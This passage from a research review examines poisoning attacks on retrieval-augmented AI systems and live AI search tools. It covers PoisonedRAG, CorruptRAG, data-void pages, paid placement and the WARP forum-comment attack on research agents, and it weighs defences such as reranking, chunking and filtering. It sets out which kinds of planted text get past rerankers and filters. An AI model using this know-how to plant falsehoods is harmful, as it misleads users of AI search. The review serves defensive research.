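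A near-duplicate rule groups texts by shared wording or by embedding similarity and keeps one from each group. Such a rule should be a greater obstacle to PoisonedRAG, because its five black-box passages all begin with the same question and assert the same answer. If the rule kept one of the five and genuine passages filled the other four places, the controlled flip rates would predict a success rate of 48% on Natural Questions, 54% on HotpotQA and 44% on MS MARCO, compared with 91% to 99% for the full attack. If two planted passages remained, the predicted rate would rise to between 64% and 76%.

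A limit of one result per website would have the same effect if the attacker had posted all five passages on one site. If the passages were on five sites, it would have no effect. The attacker's cost would therefore depend on the number of sites as well as the number of passages. (In a corpus built entirely from Wikipedia, the limit would have to apply to pages or editors instead.)

Neither rule removes a single planted passage, since it has no duplicate. The rules could slightly help the attacker. If four news sites carry the same agency report with the correct answer, a near-duplicate rule keeps one copy, and the planted passage then competes with one correct passage instead of four.

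These are predictions from the flip rates, since none of the poisoning experiments described here tests near-duplicate removal or a per-site limit. Such a test may exist elsewhere.

### Reranking

A reranker reads the question and each candidate passage together. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so a system typically reranks only the best candidates from the first search. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reranker scored 100 candidates and kept five.

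Rerankers learn from questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, so a high score means that a text looks like a good answer to the question, whether or not it is true. A planted passage that restates the question and immediately answers it looks like a very good answer, while a genuine passage may mention the answer only in passing, in a paragraph about something else. But a reranker can also detect when the parts of a passage don't fit together, which may lower the score of a paragraph with the question pasted in front of it.

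Experiments give very different estimates of how much reranking helps. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Study | Planted for each question | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5 PoisonedRAG passages | 73% | 32–35% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 false statements without the question | 37% | 28–30% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 CorruptRAG passages, rewritten | 85% | 27% |
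| Qian | 1 white-box passage | 58% | 47% |
| Jung and colleagues | 10 PoisonedRAG passages | not reported | 63–67% |
| Jung and colleagues | 1 CorruptRAG passage | not reported | 47–61% |

(Yang and colleagues' figures are for Llama-3-8B with two rerankers. Jung and colleagues' ranges cover three open models.)

In Yang and colleagues' test, reranking cut the average number of PoisonedRAG passages in the top five from about 4.6 to 1.2. When there was no attack, it also raised the share of correct answers from 33% to between 37% and 41%. The researchers had trained the rerankers further on 1,000 questions from each dataset, using only genuine text.

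But they also describe adding the target question to every candidate before reranking, which is not standard. This gives every passage the feature that PoisonedRAG relies on to rank highly, and the results suggest that it mattered a great deal. Without reranking, PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded 36 percentage points more often than plain false statements. With one of the rerankers, the lead shrank to seven points.

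Jung and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across three question sets, PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 62% to 69% of questions after reranking, which they attribute to the repeated question making the passages look more relevant. Their larger budget of ten passages may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because a single CorruptRAG passage succeeded for 74% to 81% of HotpotQA questions in their tests, while five succeeded for only 7% to 16% in Yang and colleagues' tests. How the reranker is trained and used must matter more than whether a system has one.

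#### Chunking and reranking together

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, report the largest drop. They compared a plain system with one that also split documents into chunks and reranked them. With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13% on Natural Questions, from 88% to 17% on HotpotQA and from 85% to 15% on MS MARCO. Five other models gave similar results, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

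Chunking can separate a planted document's false claim from the repeated question that helps it rank well, so the chunk containing the claim ranks lower. To measure this, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of the document's best chunk by that of the whole document. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was only 0.32.

The test changed chunking and reranking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It may also overstate the effect on PoisonedRAG as published. A question followed by a 30-word claim is usually well under 300 characters, so it should fit in a 512-character chunk, giving a ratio close to 1. Nie and colleagues' figures imply a median of about 0.71 at that size, which suggests their planted documents were longer than PoisonedRAG's.

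#### Passages that a reranker favours

Both papers also tested passages that read as focused, self-contained answers. Yang and colleagues' black-box version succeeded on 63% to 67% of questions from Natural Questions when the system used reranking and Llama-3-8B, about twice PoisonedRAG's rate. A white-box version, made with access to the reranker, succeeded on 59% with one passage planted per question. Nie and colleagues' passages, tuned with a similar reranker, succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions across all models and question sets tested, despite chunking and reranking.

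Reranking helps most against passages that rank highly through crude methods. It is much less reliable against a false passage that looks like the best answer, because rerankers are designed to favor passages that appear to answer the query best.

### Favouring trusted sources

A search system may also consider a passage's source, for example by multiplying its relevance score by a weight for that source. A planted passage that scores 0.90 on an unknown site with a weight of 0.7 would get a final score of 0.63, and would rank below a genuine passage that scores 0.70 on a fully trusted site with a weight of 1.

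Weighting passages by how trusted their source is lowers P(m) only if the attacker cannot write on a trusted site. A false edit to Wikipedia would have Wikipedia's weight until someone removed it. Weighting also lowers the rank of genuine passages on new or obscure sites along with planted ones, which makes answers worse when the best evidence is on those sites.

A system could instead show the model each passage's source and let it weigh the passages itself, which would affect f(m). This may not work well because, as described earlier, models respond more consistently to signs of recency than to signs of source. None of the poisoning experiments described here measures source weighting or near-duplicate removal, though both are plausible defences.

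### Filtering out suspicious text

A filter removes retrieved passages before the model reads them, or screens the whole corpus in advance. The main types check for different signs of planting, some of which appear only when an attacker plants several passages.

#### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n words (in practice, words or parts of words), it is:

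perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(word given the words before it))

If a language model gives every word in a passage a probability of 1 in 30, the passage's perplexity is 30. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity, so a filter can remove passages above a threshold. The filter scores each passage separately, so it is equally effective whether an attacker plants one passage or five.

Perplexity filtering works badly against fluent text. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted passages would also remove a large fraction of genuine ones. It is unclear exactly what they measured, because they say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer (a tool for splitting text into pieces), not a language model. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 and found average perplexities of 55 for their black-box passages and 32 for genuine ones on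 Natural Questions, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. In Qian's test, a threshold of 50 caught 94% of the passages from Joint-GCG, an attack that tunes its text with gradients, but only 9% of Qian's own.

A filter that screens the whole corpus can remove many genuine passages even if its error rate is small. If a filter caught 90% of the 500 passages that Zou and colleagues planted among 2,681,468 texts, and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, it would remove 450 planted passages and about 26,800 genuine ones. Fewer than 2% of the removed texts would be planted. Screening only the retrieved passages avoids most of this loss but adds work to every question.

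#### Copied questions and dense wording

Jung and colleagues tested a filter that removes any retrieved passage containing a close copy of the user's question. It takes little compute and works well against attacks that repeat the question. With the filter, PoisonedRAG's success rate was between 7% and 12% across three open models and three question sets, and some of those answers would probably have been wrong without an attack. Accuracy barely fell, because genuine passages rarely contain the full question. But the filter would not remove a false statement that doesn't repeat the question, such as Korn's encyclopedia-style passage.

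Edemacu and colleagues look for a broader pattern. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then counts how often words related to the question or that answer occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it:

density = occurrences of related words / number of different words

A planted passage with 12 such occurrences and 24 different words scores 0.5, while a longer genuine passage with 12 occurrences and 80 different words scores 0.15. The filter removes passages that score above a threshold. A short genuine passage that answers the question directly can also score highly, so a strict threshold removes some of the best evidence. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and propose a second version of the filter, a trained classifier that combines several measures, including perplexity.

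#### Clusters and outliers

TrustRAG looks for passages whose embeddings are unusually close together, as they tend to be when someone writes several versions of one claim. It then removes passages that conflict with the model's internal knowledge. An outlier filter such as Isolation Forest instead removes passages that differ from the rest.

The number of planted passages should therefore affect the two filters in opposite ways. Jung and colleagues tested both, along with a third filter that uses a language model to screen each passage. The table shows attack success rates averaged over their three open models and three question sets.

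| Filter | PoisonedRAG, ten planted | CorruptRAG, one planted |
|---|---|---|
| Copied question | 9% | 6% |
| TrustRAG | 9% | 24% |
| Isolation Forest | 64% | 34% |
| Language model | 60% | 63% |

TrustRAG was more effective against ten passages than against one, and the reverse was true of Isolation Forest. A single passage can't form a cluster, so TrustRAG probably had to rely on its second step. The two attacks also use different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of passages. Jung and colleagues attribute Isolation Forest's success against CorruptRAG to the attack's short, fixed wording, which sets its embeddings apart from those of genuine passages.

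TrustRAG's 9% against ten similar passages is also the closest available evidence of what removing near-duplicates might achieve, but TrustRAG's second step makes it a stronger defence than deduplication alone.

### What filters remove by mistake

A filter that discards genuine evidence may barely lower scores on a standard benchmark, because the model can often answer from its training. Jung and colleagues therefore tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could know from training. They used Llama-3.1-8B and planted no passages.

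| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3% | 37% |
| Accuracy with retrieval, no filter | 29% | 49% |
| Accuracy with retrieval and TrustRAG | 6% | 44% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91% | 13% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nine in ten retrieved passages, all of them genuine, which eliminated about 90% of the accuracy that retrieval had added. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered accuracy by five points, almost half of the 12 points that retrieval had added. Changing the clustering threshold didn't solve the problem, as accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4% and 13% at settings from 0.10 to 0.99.

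Genuine reports of a single event resemble one another, which may be why a clustering filter mistakes them for planted text. The facts are also new to the model, so it can't confirm them from its own knowledge. A company's internal documents or this morning's news would have both properties, and such material is among the main reasons to use retrieval.

Results on familiar questions can give the opposite impression. When Yang and colleagues added TrustRAG to a reranked system under attack by PoisonedRAG, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29% to 41%. This exceeded the 37% the same system achieved without an attack or a filter, presumably because TrustRAG drew on what the model already knew. The attack's success rate fell from 35% to 22%. The average time per question rose from about 2 seconds to 10.

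### Checking the evidence and searching again

Some systems assess their evidence as part of answering. Self-RAG trains a language model to decide when to use retrieved passages and to criticise its own answers. CRAG (corrective RAG) uses a small additional model to judge how relevant the retrieved passages are. Zou and colleagues ran their five-passage attack against both, and against an agent that could search several times before answering. The table shows the attack's black-box success rates.

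| Question set | Standard system | Self-RAG | CRAG | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 91% | 73% | 74% | 52% |

Self-RAG and CRAG lowered attack success by 12 to 23 points. Planted passages made up the same share of the initial results as in the standard system, so the difference arose after retrieval. Relevance checks can't do much more than this, because the planted passages are relevant and differ from good evidence only in being false. Self-RAG also uses its own specially trained model, so part of its advantage may come from the model rather than the checking.

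The agent resisted the attack best. It writes its own search queries, such as a television series name and season number instead of the full question, so planted passages that copy the question lose some of their advantage. It can also look for more evidence when the first results are inconclusive. The drop was largest on HotpotQA, at 41 points. An agent can search separately for each fact in such a question, and a passage written to answer the whole question may match these searches less closely. Zou and colleagues give no retrieval figures for the agent, so we can't tell whether it found fewer planted passages or handled them better.

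### Combining the stages

Qian tested several stages separately and together on the 361,000-passage corpus, with one white-box passage planted per question. The last two rows add a majority vote on separate answers, as in RobustRAG. The last column is the success rate divided by the retrieval hit rate, a rough estimate of f(1).

| Pipeline | Planted passage in top five | Attack success | Success when retrieved |
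|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 77% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Hybrid search | 68% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Embedding search and reranker | 62% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 55% | 41.5% | 76% |
| Embedding search and vote | 77% | 38.2% | 50% |
| Hybrid search, reranker and vote | 55% | 25.6% | 47% |

Hybrid search and reranking more often kept the planted passage from reaching the model, but when it did reach the model, the attack succeeded about three-quarters of the time, whichever search had found the passage. Almost all the benefit of these defences therefore came from changing P(m). Voting didn't affect retrieval, but it lowered f(1) by about a third. Because the two kinds of defence change different terms of the formula, their effects multiply, and together they cut the attack's success rate by more than half.

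The reranker added about 120 milliseconds per question, and the full combination took six times as long as the basic system. Larger rerankers helped a little more. One with ten times as many parameters lowered the share of planted passages in the top ten from 73% to 68%, but added 340 milliseconds. When Qian let the attacker account for hybrid search and the reranker, the attack's success rate against those two stages rose only from 41.5% to 44.1%, and each passage took more than three times as long to make.

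## Small plants in live AI search

Public AI search tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity search a constantly changing index of the web, and outsiders can't see the index, the ranking or the passages given to the model. To test such a tool, researchers publish a page, ask questions over days or weeks, and check whether the answers cite the page or repeat a detail found only there. These measures are looser than the attack success rate used so far, because an answer can cite a page and still contradict its claims.

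### Questions with almost no genuine evidence

Most live tests use what researchers call a data void, a search term or question with little or no reliable content. One page can then supply nearly all the evidence, so success there is a poor guide to well-documented questions, where a planted page has to compete with genuine ones.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 data voids and published one page for each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and another defined the invented term "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source. The rate depended heavily on where the page was published.

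| Location of the page | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google for indexing | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when the page was on an established site and had almost no competition, it was absent from 44% of answers. Of all 504 answers, 149 cited or used a planted page, and 40 of those included a warning, for example that nobody had confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, presented the planted content without a warning. Sceptical questions did not reliably keep the page out, but 41% of the answers that cited or used it in response to them included a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions.

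All the questions referred to the invented subject, so the attacker would first have to get people to ask about it. Guerra and colleagues give the example of an invented children's supplement, Ulvexa. Someone could praise it in a parents' forum and urge others to look it up. The test covers questions about Ulvexa, but not general questions about which supplements are safe for children.

Some voids were much easier to exploit than others. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page. Only one in nine answers used a page that made an absurd claim about the heavily covered Epstein case, but that page was also on a newer site, so news coverage may not explain the whole difference. Claims tied to recent events did best overall, and conspiracy theories did worst. Adding statistics, citations and a summary to a page made no detectable difference.

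### An invented concept on ten search tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI search tools, including six that mainly serve the Chinese web. Southern (2026), covering the study in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-web tools had cited an invented concept, while other topics mostly failed to get cited.

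The researchers identified the sites each tool cited most often, then chose nine that accept posts from the public. On each site they published three articles, one about an invented concept, one about an invented product and one taking a side in a technology debate. Every article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, that the researchers could look for in the tools' answers. They then asked the tools five questions per topic each day for a week.

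| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers repeating a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Eight tools cited the concept, including all four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). Of those four, none cited the invented product and only Perplexity cited the opinion article.

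The last two columns count answers only from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic, so they exclude tools that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. If each topic accounted for about a third of the answers, roughly 39% of those about the concept cited an article, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

The AI systems often cited an article without using its distinctive claims. After its first citation of the concept, Perplexity cited an article in 37% of answers but never repeated a marker. The figures were 35% and 10% for ChatGPT, and 94% and 53% for Grok.

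Competition from genuine pages probably explains much of the failure on the opinion topic, which people had already discussed widely. The product result is harder to explain, because the product's name was as new as the concept's. But the questions about it were requests for comparisons and buying advice, so pages about real products may have competed with the planted ones. Liu and colleagues do not isolate a cause, since the topics differed in several ways.

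A follow-up test suggests that the result for the first invented concept extends to others. The researchers tried ten more invented topics, including products, places and entertainment, with three posts for each. Nine produced at least one citation or marker, typically on about half the tools, while the tenth produced neither on any tool. Of the 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post.

### Where the text appears and how many copies there are

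In a benchmark, every planted passage is in the corpus from the start. On the web, a search engine must first find and index the planted page, and may then rank it too low to be included in the model's input.

Liu and colleagues compared hosting sites using five pairs of matched articles about little-known places. One article in each pair went on a site that AI search tools often cited, and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. They then added posts on the less-cited sites to see how many it would take to catch up. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts, while 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

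Adding posts on one well-cited site helped, but with diminishing returns. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles on Sohu, a Chinese media site, using a different invented topic for each number of articles.

| Articles on Sohu | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations across ten tools | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Citations rose about fivefold when the number of articles rose twentyfold. The effect on users may have grown even less, because one answer can cite several of the articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, however many there were. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, so differences between topics could also explain part of the rise.

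An attacker can often post on the sites that AI search cites frequently. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms linked to such sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Some search operators also run publishing platforms. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a promotional network aimed at Chinese AI assistants, describes Baidu's Baijiahao as one of the hosts cited most often in Baidu's own AI overviews.

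People also sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and the vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase on a topic with no real competition, so it shows that the service can work but doesn't establish a success rate.

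### Answers that change from day to day

Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. A test that stopped after 48 hours could have missed ChatGPT's citation. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily for 25 days, until more than 80% of each model's outcomes matched the previous run.

Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove its effect. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on day 11, but Doubao and several other tools still cited them on some of the next four days, probably from cached copies or an outdated index. In the laboratory, by contrast, removing planted passages immediately reversed nearly all the false answers.

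Live tools also have no fixed retrieval depth that an outsider can look up. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. Liu and colleagues used different questions and counted 12.6 citations per question for ChatGPT. A model may also read pages that it doesn't cite, so we can't use these numbers as k.

### A 13-word comment in simulated search

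*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a 13-word forum comment that steers AI research agents. The attack, called WARP, adds text to a page that search engines already return for many questions on a topic, such as a popular Reddit thread, so the attacker doesn't need to get a new page indexed and ranked.

The researchers simulated the attack without altering any live pages. Three open-source agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) sent real queries to Google through a commercial interface, and software added the planted text to the results before the agents read them. The planted text recommended a fictional product, service or business, and the attack succeeded if the agent's report named it. The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

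| Agent | Altered page returned | Report names the target, if page returned | Report names the target, all runs | All runs, three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% | 41% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% | 46% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% | 33% |

The widely reported range of 38% to 62% combines attacks on one page with attacks on several, and counts only runs in which the search returned an altered page. With one altered page, the success rate over all runs was 22% to 37%. As in the earlier formula, this overall rate is the product of the rates at the two stages. In Co-STORM, for example, it is 61% × 51%, or about 31%.

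The planted text competed with genuine pages in this test, but it could succeed without displacing them. In one example, 12 words promoted a fictional Mexican restaurant in Austin, and the agent listed it alongside several real ones. Adding a name to a list of recommendations is easier than replacing the correct answer to a factual question. Success also varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, the agents named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports and a fictional cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

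The 13-word result also depends on the planted words appearing in the short extract, typically about 25 words, shown with a search result. A search engine might not select a real comment for that extract. The researchers also tested full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved in this test, and 18% to 31% of all reports named the target.

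Zhang and colleagues checked which sources commercial agents cited for the same questions, but did not attack the agents, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. Sites with user-generated content supplied 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's equivalent. Gemini's agent therefore seems more exposed to this kind of attack, though it may handle a planted comment differently from the open-source agents.

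### Hoaxes and accidents

Individual cases show that false pages reach AI answers outside planned experiments, but they can't show how often. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake preprints. According to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeated it as real, although the papers stated that "this entire paper is made up". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* adds that the papers credited their funding to the "Galactic Triad". No genuine source on the condition existed, so this was another data void. Some of the answers might have come from training data instead of a live search.

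AI search tools can respond differently to the same page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* describes a parody paper that mentioned "Kyloren syndrome", named after a *Star Wars* character. Google presented the syndrome as real, Perplexity did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT identified it as satire.

In another hoax, Reddit users invented a story that JD Vance had bitten Donald Trump and given him rabies. They spread it with fake posts, screenshots and a sham website, as Antipov reported in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026). Tom's Guide reported one result in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. News coverage of a living president contradicts that answer, but few genuine pages would have addressed the rabies story. A well-covered subject like Trump can thus have a data void around a particular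 claim. Because a group of people spread the story in several forms, we can't tell from this case how few posts would have been enough.

Some false pages mislead AI search tools without any attack. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (ProPublica), Elliott (2026) described how a real company's fictional website influenced Google's answers and nearly convinced him that he had missed something major in a story. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a February 2025 case in which Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers.

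### Responses from companies and moderators

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the operators of all ten tools. The operators of six (ChatGPT, Doubao, Google AI, Kimi, Perplexity and Qwen) acknowledged the report and said they would consider the findings in future work. Guerra and colleagues separately told OpenAI that ChatGPT's interface revealed its detailed search queries, which could help an attacker decide what to write.

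Publicity has sometimes changed chatbots' answers about a particular falsehood, but correcting one known falsehood does not protect against others. NDTV reports that chatbots began to answer differently about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström posted about her experiment.

Moderators can act sooner because they control the page. After an early version of the WARP paper appeared, a Reddit community for medical supplements recognised it was already a target of similar promotion and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The agent named a non-existent compound in just 10% of its reports, mainly because the search returned the planted text for only 22% of questions.

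### Measuring a poison budget on a live tool

None of these studies measures how many pages it takes to replace a correct answer on a well-documented question. A controlled test would need to:

- Choose harmless questions that the tool answers correctly on repeated tries before any planting, and record how many genuine pages it cites
- Assign questions at random to different numbers of planted pages, including none, and vary the type of hosting site separately
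- Record when each page enters the index, whether the tool cites it, and whether the answer endorses the false claim
- Ask each question in fresh sessions over several weeks, and note any change in the model or the interface

Such a test would need about 200 questions per group to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups, with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 planted pages per question, would need 1,000 questions and 3,600 planted pages in total. Comparing two types of site would double the number of pages to 7,200.

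Repeating the same questions can't replace testing more of them, because answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. If a study collects n answers, with m per question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the number of independent answers it is worth is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Guerra and colleagues collected nine answers per data void and estimated a correlation of about 0.37 between answers for the same void, after accounting for factors such as hosting. By that rough guide, their 504 answers carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on their 31% success rate is about eight percentage points instead of four.

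The main obstacle is ethical, because thousands of false pages about well-documented subjects could mislead real users, and deleting the pages would not immediately remove their claims from every answer. A search company could avoid this by adding the pages to a private copy of its index and running its normal system on that copy. It could also record which passages the model received, which outside researchers can't do.
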